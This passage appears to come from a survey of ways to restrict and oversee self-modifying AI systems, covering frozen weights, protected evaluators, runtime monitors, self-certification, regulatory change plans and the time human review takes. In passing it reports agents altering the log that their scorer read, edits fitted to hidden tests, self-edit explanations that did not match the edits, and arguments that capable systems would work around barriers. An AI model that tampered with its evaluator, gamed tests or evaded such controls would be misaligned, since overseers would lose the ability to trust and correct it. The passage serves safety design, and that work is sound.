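5. The computer sends a different sequence, and the constructors build a product instead.

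If the computer stops sending, all billion constructors stop. A billion of von Neumann's machines would carry on, because each has its own plans.

Freitas and Merkle consider the architecture "inherently safe" because a constructor can't function alone. The architecture also makes the constructors smaller and lets an operator switch them quickly to a new product. In living cells, the nucleus similarly sends out chemical messages, and structures called ribosomes use them to build proteins. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle cite, blocking one type of message cut production of the corresponding protein by 98%.

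On paper, the architecture passes all four tests. An inspector only has to confirm that each constructor has no memory or processor to hold a plan, rather than search it for a forbidden one. Leaving out only the plan would not be enough, because Laing's machines start without a description and produce one by inspecting themselves. The description still exists, but it is now in the central computer. If that computer were an autonomous system that could rewrite the plans, the restriction would apply to the constructors but not to the system as a whole.

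Designers can withhold materials in the same way. In the "vitamin architecture", a replicator needs a part that it cannot make or find in nature. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended both kinds of dependence in its safety guidelines of 1999–2000. Freitas and Merkle report that, for machines that must carry their own plans, the guidelines recommended encrypting the plans so that any copying error would scramble them completely, making evolution by small mutations practically impossible.

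A restriction should also fail safely. The rules of the televised contest BattleBots, which Freitas and Merkle quote, require a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second if the remote control stops transmitting. The broadcast architecture also fails safely, because a replicator does nothing without a signal. Safeguards inside the replicator have a weaker record. For example, genes meant to stop modified crops from spreading had only limited success.

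### Withholding code, weights and sensors

A general-purpose robot or language model can't be as simple as one of Merkle's constructors, but a designer can still withhold parts of its self-description. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, says a system can start improving itself only if it has access to its own source code, has a model of itself, and concludes that its goal requires self-improvement. He suggests protecting the code with cryptography and withholding specialist knowledge about the system's design.

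An operating system can enforce an exact rule that a program may not open a certain file, but it is much harder to keep the program from knowing what the file contains. A language model may have learned about its own architecture from its training data, and if its developers have published its weights, it must also be denied internet access so that it can't download them.

One countermeasure is to rearrange what the system might have memorised. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests how well language models can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. It regenerates the networks and shuffles their internal units so that the models can't rely on remembered locations. Suppose two units have values $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network's output is $2h_1 + 5h_2$. If the units swap places along with their weights and are renumbered, the output becomes $5h_1 + 2h_2$. The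 network still computes the same thing, but anyone who remembered that the important weight came second would now change the wrong one.

A system can infer much of what its designer withholds by observing its own behaviour. The Cornell robot, for example, could infer its body plan from tilt readings, though not reliably. A designer who removes some of a robot's sensors may not be able to predict what it could infer from the rest. Removing sensors also makes legitimate repairs harder, and a system that knows too little about itself can damage itself by accident.

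Withholding weights usually makes little difference, because most coding agents never read them. Withholding source code from an agent whose job is to improve that code would keep it from doing that job. Neither restriction prevents a search that needs only a score, such as a genetic algorithm.

### Limits on trials and computing time

A blind search needs many trials, so a limit on trials can stop it. Thompson's evolved circuit took about 250,000 trials, whereas Cully and colleagues' robot typically needed about eight, because its map already contained good candidates. Such a limit therefore restricts a system less if it starts with more knowledge.

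Language models provide a more extreme example in WeightBench, where some tasks require them to write a small network starting with every weight at zero. The strongest models could produce a working game player without running it. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.829 out of 1 and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.863. Limits on trials were more effective for large networks. No agent came close to what conventional training could achieve when repairing a language model.

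A limit on trials can also reduce the testing that catches bad edits. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra edit two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, in 16 separate searches. In each search, Astra could make 50 requests to run the model, both to find an edit and to confirm that it worked, and could carry out 300 other analyses. In six searches it kept the original weights, mostly because it could not confirm an apparent gain. One rejected edit had gained 29.7 percentage points on development problems but lost 0.35 on held-out ones. A separate allowance for final tests, outside the system's control, would let a designer limit the search without reducing those tests.

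How restrictive a limit is also depends on its unit. Fan and colleagues set a limit of 20 runs of the network, but one run could cover many problems, so the limit allowed far more evidence than 20 single trials would.

A limit on computing time is exact and easy to enforce, but it can't separate permitted from forbidden computation. For some tasks, WeightBench forbids a model from running the network it is studying. Marasini and colleagues could not enforce this by capping arithmetic, because some permitted analyses of the weights need more arithmetic than running the network does. Instead, their software checks for sequences of operations that resemble a run.

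An automatic audit also looks for 28 signs of rule-breaking, such as attempts to train the network. It quarantined 39 of 312 runs, which score zero until a person judges whether they broke the rules. Nobody had reviewed any of them when the paper appeared, so the number of real violations is unknown.

### Limits on the designs and the size of a change

A designer can also limit which designs the system can express. Thompson's search was safe for the chip because no setting of the 1,800 bits could damage it. If the set of possible designs is small enough, people can test all of them. For example, if a delivery robot may change only two settings, each with eight possible values, there are 64 combinations. At 20 minutes each, someone could test them all in less than a day, and any change the robot made later would already have been tested under the test conditions. With 20 such settings, there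 would be more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

This restriction passes the first three tests easily, but it can exclude the best design. It is most useful when the designer already knows roughly what kind of change the system will need.

Limiting the size of a change may seem a natural way to limit its effect. Hu and colleagues' experiments show why that can fail. Three independent searches for a way to improve the small model's mathematics all edited the same table of weights:

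| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Main search | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| First repeat | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Second repeat | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

A limit of 2,000 weights would have allowed the most effective edit and blocked the other two. But a harmful edit can be just as small. Fan and colleagues disabled a 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one table. Small edits are still easier to read and undo, but an edit's size does not predict its effect.

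WeightBench therefore measures side effects directly. It disqualifies an edit that exceeds its size limit and scores the others by

$$S = G \times e^{-2.23D} \times (1 - 0.1u) \times (1 - 0.1r).$$

$G$ is the gain on the task, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the loss on unrelated benchmarks. $u$ is the share of the permitted change that the edit uses, and $r$ is the share of the permitted runs and other probes that the model has used. Suppose an edit has a gain of 0.8 and a 10% loss on unrelated benchmarks, and uses half the permitted change and all the permitted probes. Its score is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.55$. A 10% loss on unrelated benchmarks lowers the score by a fifth, while using the whole permitted change lowers it by only a tenth. The score accounts for harm only to the abilities that the benchmarks measure.

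### Limits on writing

Read-only memory is the simplest restriction on writing. If a chip has no circuit for changing its contents, the rest of the system cannot alter them, and an inspector can compare them with the original bit by bit. Any mistake in the contents also stays until somebody replaces the chip.

Code signing allows updates but requires the developer to approve them. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. The fingerprint is a short number that in practice changes if any character of the program changes. Before the program starts, a loader in the fixed part of the system recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. The system can write any number of new versions, but the loader starts only those with a valid signature.

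Startup is a good time to check a new version's signature. Turchin points out that a program may crash if it overwrites the instructions it is running, so it will probably edit a copy and restart. The signature proves that the key holder approved the new version, but not that the version is good.

Turchin also suggests physically separating program memory from working memory, which most current computers don't do. The separation is exact for the processor's own instructions but less clear for a language model, whose weights and prompts are data to the processor yet determine most of what the model does. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote the weights of networks that played unfamiliar games, and the paper calls the results "programs in network form". It also examined 21 networks that another group had released for language tasks. In these, 99%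 of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two, as one would expect from deliberate construction. A system that can't change its code but can freely write weights could therefore still install new programs.

Freezing the weights closes this gap. The rule is exact, and an inspector can check it by comparing the fingerprint of the weights before and after. All the coding agents described earlier improved by rewriting the scaffold while their models' weights stayed fixed. Freezing the weights therefore sacrifices little performance, but it is also a weak barrier to improvement.

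### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Protecting the evaluator prevents a system from raising its score by changing the test, but the protection has to cover everything the evaluator reads. Hiding the scoring function from the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents was not enough, because they could still change the log that the function searched.

WeightBench takes its scores from a separate ledger, not from what the agent reports. Each entry has a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

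$$f_k = H(f_{k-1}, e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is the new entry and $H$ is the rule that calculates the fingerprint. If someone alters entry 3 of 100, its fingerprint changes, and so do the 97 that follow. An inspector who has kept a copy of the last fingerprint can detect the change. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or the agent could replace the whole chain.

A system can also gradually fit its edits to a hidden test without reading it if it can submit thousands of edits and see each score. In later sessions, Fan and colleagues limited this risk by allowing only one check on the reserved problems.

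### The restrictions in a weight-editing session

Fan and colleagues combined several of these restrictions. The model did its analysis in a Python session without a graphics processor, the hardware normally used to run large networks. The session blocked any code that loaded a model or started another process, so the model could run itself only through the 20 counted runs. The surrounding software enforced these exact limits, and the researchers could count the runs afterwards.

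The session did not block access to files, so the researchers had to check the model's code afterwards. That is feasible for a few hundred runs but not for millions. WeightBench restricts access more strongly by using the operating system to isolate the agent from all files except those for its task.

Some of the exact rules stood in for vaguer aims. For example, the ban on multiplying a whole table of weights by one number was meant to prevent a certain effect on behaviour, but it covers only one simple kind of edit.

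The sessions also had a less cautious default than the broadcast architecture. When a session in the first series ran out of time or runs, the software submitted whatever edit was on the disk. Discarding unfinished edits would have been safer, though it might have lost some useful ones.

The model still improved under these restrictions. WeightBench is less encouraging on the fourth test. The researchers' reference solutions use only what the agent can access for 21 of the 42 tasks. The rest need privileged access, such as conventional training on sample prompts, so they don't show that an agent could succeed under the restrictions.

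### Improvement by another route

Omohundro (2008) argues that blocking one kind of self-modification does not remove the reason for it. A system given a "revulsion" to changing its own machine code could still reach its goals more easily with a faster algorithm, so it would have a motive to get that benefit another way. It might build an improved version of itself, build an assistant that runs the algorithm, or hire someone else to do the work. It might also build an interpreted layer, a program that follows instructions stored as data, and improve those instructions without touching the machine code. Omohundro expected external barriers to fail too, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve, leading to an arms race.

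Existing systems support part of this argument. A coding agent with frozen weights that writes itself better tools and instructions has in effect improved an interpreted layer. It didn't need a desire to get around the freeze, because its task was to edit the scaffold.

Turchin divides self-improvement into levels covering hardware, learning, code, goals, other resources and the creation of further systems, with about 30 sublevels in all. Confinement can stop a system from acquiring new hardware, copying itself and perhaps rewriting its code, but the system can still learn and develop better methods of thinking. Turchin guesses that this alone might make it 10 to 1,000 times more intelligent.

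He also supposes that each sublevel could double a system's power and that the gains multiply, so 30 doublings would increase its power about a billionfold. If restrictions closed 20 of the sublevels, the remaining 10 would still increase it by a factor of 1,024. The doubling is an assumption, and gains that overlap would not multiply, so the calculation shows only that a system could still improve a lot with most routes closed.

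Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubts that designers could separate safe improvements from unsafe ones. In an interview with Creighton (2019), in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, he considered allowing only limited changes, such as software updates and memory upgrades. He thought that preventing even one specific kind of modification would require such a deep understanding of self-improvement that it would probably be enough to make all self-improvement safe. He also argued that the purpose is to build systems whose successors are too capable for people to assess in advance. People must therefore be able to trust the parent system's reasoning about safety, and banning such successors would not solve that problem.

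### A border around hardware

Kumar's argument is strongest against a restriction that refers to effects, such as "no change that increases the system's ability to plan", because enforcing it would require predicting what every change does. A rule that nothing may write to a particular chip requires no such prediction, and it can be exact even though "improvement" is vaguely defined. However, it guarantees only that the chip's contents will stay the same, and the system as a whole may still become far more capable.

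That smaller guarantee can still be useful if every important action must pass through the protected part. Suppose a delivery robot can rewrite its route planner freely, but a read-only circuit between the computer and the motors limits its speed to one metre per second. The limit holds whether the command comes from the original planner, a rewritten one, an assistant or an interpreted layer. It would not apply to a second robot built without the circuit. Preventing that would require another restriction, perhaps on access to parts, as in the vitamin architecture.

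Making a system's goals read-only would have a similar benefit. The system could simulate how it would act with different goals, but it would still judge the simulated plans by its fixed goals before acting on them. This works only if the simulation cannot directly control the system's actions.

Omohundro's argument still applies, because a capable system might look for a way around the protected part or persuade someone to replace it. But the designer now has to find every path to an action rather than recognise every possible improvement. That may be manageable for a robot with six motors, but it probably isn't for an agent with internet access and permission to run any code.

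How strongly a system resists a restriction may also depend on what the restriction protects. Omohundro expects most systems to protect their own goals and, as he writes on his website Self-Aware Systems (2007), their measures of success. If so, a lock on goals would meet less resistance than a lock on code. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent is an exception, because a false reward serves it as well as a real one.

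In *AI Will Not Want To Self-Improve*, Peter Salib questions whether a capable system would want to improve itself at all. He argued on a Lawfare podcast that recursive self-improvement is less dangerous than the standard account suggests if systems learn to recognise its risks before they can improve themselves. Such systems would have less reason to try to get around a restriction, but designers can't rely on the abilities appearing in that order.

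A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, argues that the most direct path to rapid improvement is the automation of research and development, in which self-transforming agents have "no natural role". If so, even perfect restrictions on each system's ability to modify itself would not block the main route, because developers would install the improvements themselves. Turchin likewise calls his restrictions local measures, since another team could build a system without them.

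### The restrictions compared

The table applies the four tests to each restriction. Its last row shows the general ban that Omohundro and Kumar consider unworkable.

| Restriction | Exact? | Enforced from outside? | Checkable? | Is the system still useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plans, memory or processor on board | Yes | Yes, by controlling the broadcast | Yes, by inspecting the parts | Yes, for simple construction |
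| No access to source code or weights | For files, but not for knowledge | Yes | For files only | Yes, unless its job is to edit them |
| Fewer sensors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less able to detect damage |
| Limited trials or computing time | Yes, with a clear unit | Yes | Yes, by counting | Yes, but it may test its changes less |
| Limited set of designs | Yes | Yes | Yes, completely if the set is small | Yes, if the set contains a good design |
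| Limited size of change | Yes | Yes | Yes, but size does not predict effect | Often |
| Read-only memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, bit by bit | Yes, but mistakes are harder to fix |
| Signed code | Yes | Yes, by the loader | Yes | Yes, with slower updates |
| Separate code and data | For machine instructions, but not for weights or prompts | Yes | For machine instructions | Yes |
| Frozen weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by fingerprint | Yes |
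| Evaluator out of reach | Yes, if it includes everything the evaluator reads | Yes | Yes, with a protected log | Yes, if the score measures the right thing |
| No self-improvement of any kind | No | No known method | No | It could not even learn |

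## Approving a change before it takes effect

A designer can let a system write any change, provided that something outside the changed part determines when the change takes effect and how much control it gets. Long before language models could edit code, engineers in factories and aviation had to replace parts of running systems with versions they did not fully trust.

### A simple controller in reserve

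*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a better process its own researchers had found. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, so the line manager refused to risk another change.

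Redundant computers do not solve this problem. Many critical systems run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. If engineers upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it, so even a perfect upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a monitor. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but the monitor hands control to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned parts because realistic systems of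 this kind cannot yet be completely verified.

Sha and colleagues also designed a procedure for replacing a controller while the machine runs:

1. The system starts the new controller alongside the old one.
2. The new controller receives live data and calculates commands, which the system monitors but does not use.
3. The system waits until those commands have settled.
4. It turns off the old controller's output and turns on the new one's.

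This procedure does not depend on who wrote the new controller, so it would work equally well for one the system wrote itself. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they wanted. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

### One switch on a pendulum

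Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the idea to a neural network that had to balance a rod swinging freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The network ran under Linux in one isolated part of the computer. The backup controller, the monitor and all access to the motor were in another, safe part. The network could only send a number to the safe part, which controlled whether that number reached the motor.

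Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates an instability index,

$$r = x^{\top} P x,$$

where $x$ lists the angles of the arm and the rod and the speed at which each is changing. $P$ is a fixed table of numbers that the researchers calculated for the backup controller. The index is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced, and the backup should be able to recover from any state in which it is below 1.

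A simplified index, with invented numbers, shows how a switch happens. Let $\theta$ be the rod's tilt in degrees and $\omega$ its speed in degrees per second, and let $r = (\theta/20)^2 + (\omega/100)^2$. Suppose that someone pushes the rod:

| Moment | Tilt | Speed | Index | Controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 2° | 10°/s | 0.02 | Neural network |
| Just after the push | 12° | 50°/s | 0.61 | Neural network |
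| The rod keeps falling | 16° | 70°/s | 1.13 | Backup |
| The backup slows it down | 8° | 10°/s | 0.17 | Backup |
| Close to balance again | 5° | 10°/s | 0.07 | Neural network |

The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers might alternate rapidly near the boundary. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. The slowest round trip took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond limit.

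The boundary depends on the pendulum and the backup, not on the network, so a person or the system itself could replace the network's weights without recalculating the boundary. The new network might still be useless, in which case the backup would control the pendulum most of the time. Runtime assurance limits the harm from a bad change, but finding out whether the change is an improvement requires a separate test.

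### When the boundary is wrong

The monitor relies on a model of the machine's body, and that model can be wrong. Nesti and colleagues varied the pendulum's physical properties by 5% in simulation and found no state on the boundary from which the backup failed to recover the pendulum. A robot that loses half a leg changes far more than that. Its old boundary might include states from which the backup can no longer save it, so a system that modifies its body needs a new boundary as well as a new controller.

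A monitor can also detect a coming violation too late for the machine to avoid it, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor starts braking 30 metres from a wall, the car will hit the wall even though the monitor correctly detected the danger.

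In principle, the pendulum's monitor should predict the next state before it allows a command, because one bad command could push the rod too far to recover. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. This caused no failures in their experiments, but they recommend considering the prediction in other designs.

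For a more complicated machine, engineers may struggle to find a backup they can verify. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement for advance proof and relies on checks while the system runs. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover whose monitor uses zones based on the distance to obstacles instead of a calculated region of recoverable states.

Runtime assurance works best when harm develops through states that a monitor can measure and a backup controller can reverse, as when a rod starts to fall. It is harder to apply to a coding agent, because no backup can recall a sent email or make a leaked password secret again.

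### Detecting that an approval no longer applies

Regulators approve a machine under certain assumptions about its condition and surroundings, and either can change after the machine enters service. In 2018 Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, proposed an architecture in which the machine detects this for itself. It has two main components:

- A self-model, which describes the machine's parts and how each should behave. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and reports only 10 times, the machine can infer that the sensor has failed.
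- A safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the original approval.

An agent, the program that makes high-level decisions, uses both models to decide whether to continue. Two other models describe the machine's tasks and how it should communicate with people.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that has to report its status to its operator at least once a second:

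$$\Box\, \Diamond_{\le 1}\, \text{send}(\text{status}, \text{operator}).$$

Here $\Box$ means "at all times", rather than "provably" as in Löb's theorem, and $\Diamond_{\le 1}$ means "within one second". Suppose that the drone's health sensors report a damaged antenna:

1. The drone updates its self-model to record that the antenna is not working.
2. According to the self-model, the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. A monitor concludes that the drone cannot send, which breaks the reporting rule, and it alerts the agent.
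3. The agent looks for a way to continue. If only reception has failed, the drone can still send its reports. Otherwise, it may have another means of communication.
4. If nothing else works, the drone makes an emergency landing.

The conclusion in step 2 is stronger than the evidence supports, because a broken antenna means only that the drone cannot perform both functions. The alarm is therefore precautionary, and the agent has to find out which function is missing.

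In what Fisher and colleagues call self-certification, a machine checks whether it is still within the limits that someone else approved. They do not expect it to recertify itself, because they define certification as an independent body's judgement of whether a system complies with the regulations. That judgement is legal rather than scientific. Certification means that the risk is acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe. A machine could gather evidence for the judgement, but it would not be independent if it judged itself.

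The system would often also lack the evidence to approve its own change. In aviation, the chance of a catastrophic failure typically has to be below one in a billion per flight hour. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so its own record could never show that a new design met the standard.

The architecture also depends on people to translate the approval into monitors. Fisher and colleagues planned to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long, informal safety documents would probably be very difficult. Like any evaluator, the safety model must be protected from changes by the machine.

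### Verifying only the decision-maker

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who co-wrote the paper, have also worked on verifying the agent separately from the rest of the machine. This is feasible if the agent is a program with explicit beliefs and reasons for each choice, because model checking can then examine every possible run of the program, or of a simplified version.

Suppose a drone's agent has three beliefs, each of which can be true or false: the antenna works, the battery is adequate and there is a safe landing site nearby. A model checker can confirm that the agent makes an acceptable choice in all eight combinations. It could not do the same for a neural network that interprets camera images, because there are far too many possible images. To test how a whole machine responds to failures, Fisher and colleagues suggest a simulated environment in which any component can fail at any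 time.

A proof of this kind covers the agent's choices, not the truth of its beliefs. If a faulty sensor reports that a broken antenna works, the agent will make the right choice for a working antenna. Separating choices from beliefs is still useful for self-modification, because a system could retrain its vision network repeatedly without invalidating the proof, as long as the network reports the same kinds of beliefs and the agent itself stays the same. Someone would still have to test each new network's accuracy.

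### Approving planned changes in advance

Regulators have traditionally approved finished products. A product that keeps changing needs either a new approval for each change or an approval that covers future versions.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, bases its guidance for machine learning on what it calls learning assurance. An applicant has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on new data. This evidence is about a particular trained model, so if an aircraft changed the model's weights in flight, the evidence would still describe the earlier version.

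EASA is also cautious about models that do not change. Issue 02 of its guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. For supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will initially accept no applications at the most critical levels. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only applications of low criticality. A proposed Issue 03 would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act.

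The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before anyone has made them. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

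Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans. Its update plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test images. The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer later uses the tests specified in the plan to decide whether an update meets it. The manufacturer must not release a version that finds only 91%. A version that also looks for tumours falls outside the plan, however well it performs, because it has a new purpose.

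The EU AI Act has a similar exception. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn after it enters the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

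Under the Act, the provider carries out many of these assessments itself, while an independent body assesses some products. The company that wants to make a change may therefore also be the one that decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Both exceptions suit a system that makes a known kind of change repeatedly. They are a poor fit for an agent that might rewrite any part of its program, because a provider cannot describe a change that nobody has thought of yet. A plan to "accept whatever raises the score" would describe only the test, so the regulator would have to rely entirely on that test, even for side effects it does not measure.

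### Developers' thresholds

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with what a model can do, rather than individual changes to it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached the lower one, High, if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the upper one, Critical, if it could fully automate AI research, or if it led to a sustained acceleration in which a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024.

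At the High threshold, OpenAI required stronger security, and at the Critical threshold it committed to stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Such thresholds can slow down a whole programme, but below them the framework doesn't require a person to approve each AI-written change a developer installs. The thresholds also depend on measuring research ability, which is much harder than checking whether a file has changed.

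Developers already use models for much of this work. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic defines leading a task as being able to complete most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI has said that whether and how to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on the ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models. None of these statements specifies which changes a person must approve.

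### The time that review takes

Fan and colleagues, whose 27-billion-parameter model edited itself, want people to stay involved in recursive self-improvement. They propose that each new version a model makes of itself be evaluated for both safety and task performance, and that a person confirm it before anyone uses it. They also imagine robots that rewrite themselves between periods of work and deployed models that keep improving wherever they fail. People would have to confirm many more new versions if such systems became common.

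The cost depends on when a person becomes involved. In the experiments in *Self-WSP* (2026), a language model proposed 11,580 edits to its own weights. Of these, 69% were invalid, although the software guaranteed that they had the right format. The paper describes 24 edited models that passed the final selection. If a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each edit and works eight hours a day, the review takes:

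| What the person reviews | Edits | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 11,580 | 724 |
| Valid proposals only | About 3,590 | 224 |
| Selected models only | 24 | 1.5 |

Reviewing every proposal would take one person almost three years. Automatic selection makes the work manageable, but the reviewer sees only edits that did well in the tests. If a test measures the wrong thing, the edits that exploit it get the best scores, so the reviewer has to examine the tests as well as the edits. Any system that tries this many edits also needs an error budget to limit how many pass by luck.

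The model's own explanations may not save the reviewer much time. Many of the explanations in *Self-WSP* were empty, described a different part of the network from the one the edit had changed, or had nothing to do with weights. In one, the model claimed that someone had mistakenly multiplied certain weights by −1.9795, which is almost exactly the average of a set of weights in its first layer. Reading the edits also cannot replace testing them. A reviewer with thirty minutes may have enough time to check the test results, but probably not to run new tests.

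Waiting for approval also slows down a system whose edits build on one another, because the system cannot start from a new version until someone approves that version. Fan and colleagues' most successful sessions each took a few hours on one graphics processor, so a half-hour review would add little time to each step if a reviewer were available. One person could keep up with one such system, but not with hundreds running day and night.

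Reviewers can save time by concentrating on changes that could cause harm no other safeguard would limit. If a walking robot has a verified backup controller and its body has not changed, a new gait could take effect without anyone reviewing it. A person would still need to approve every change to the monitor or the backup controller.
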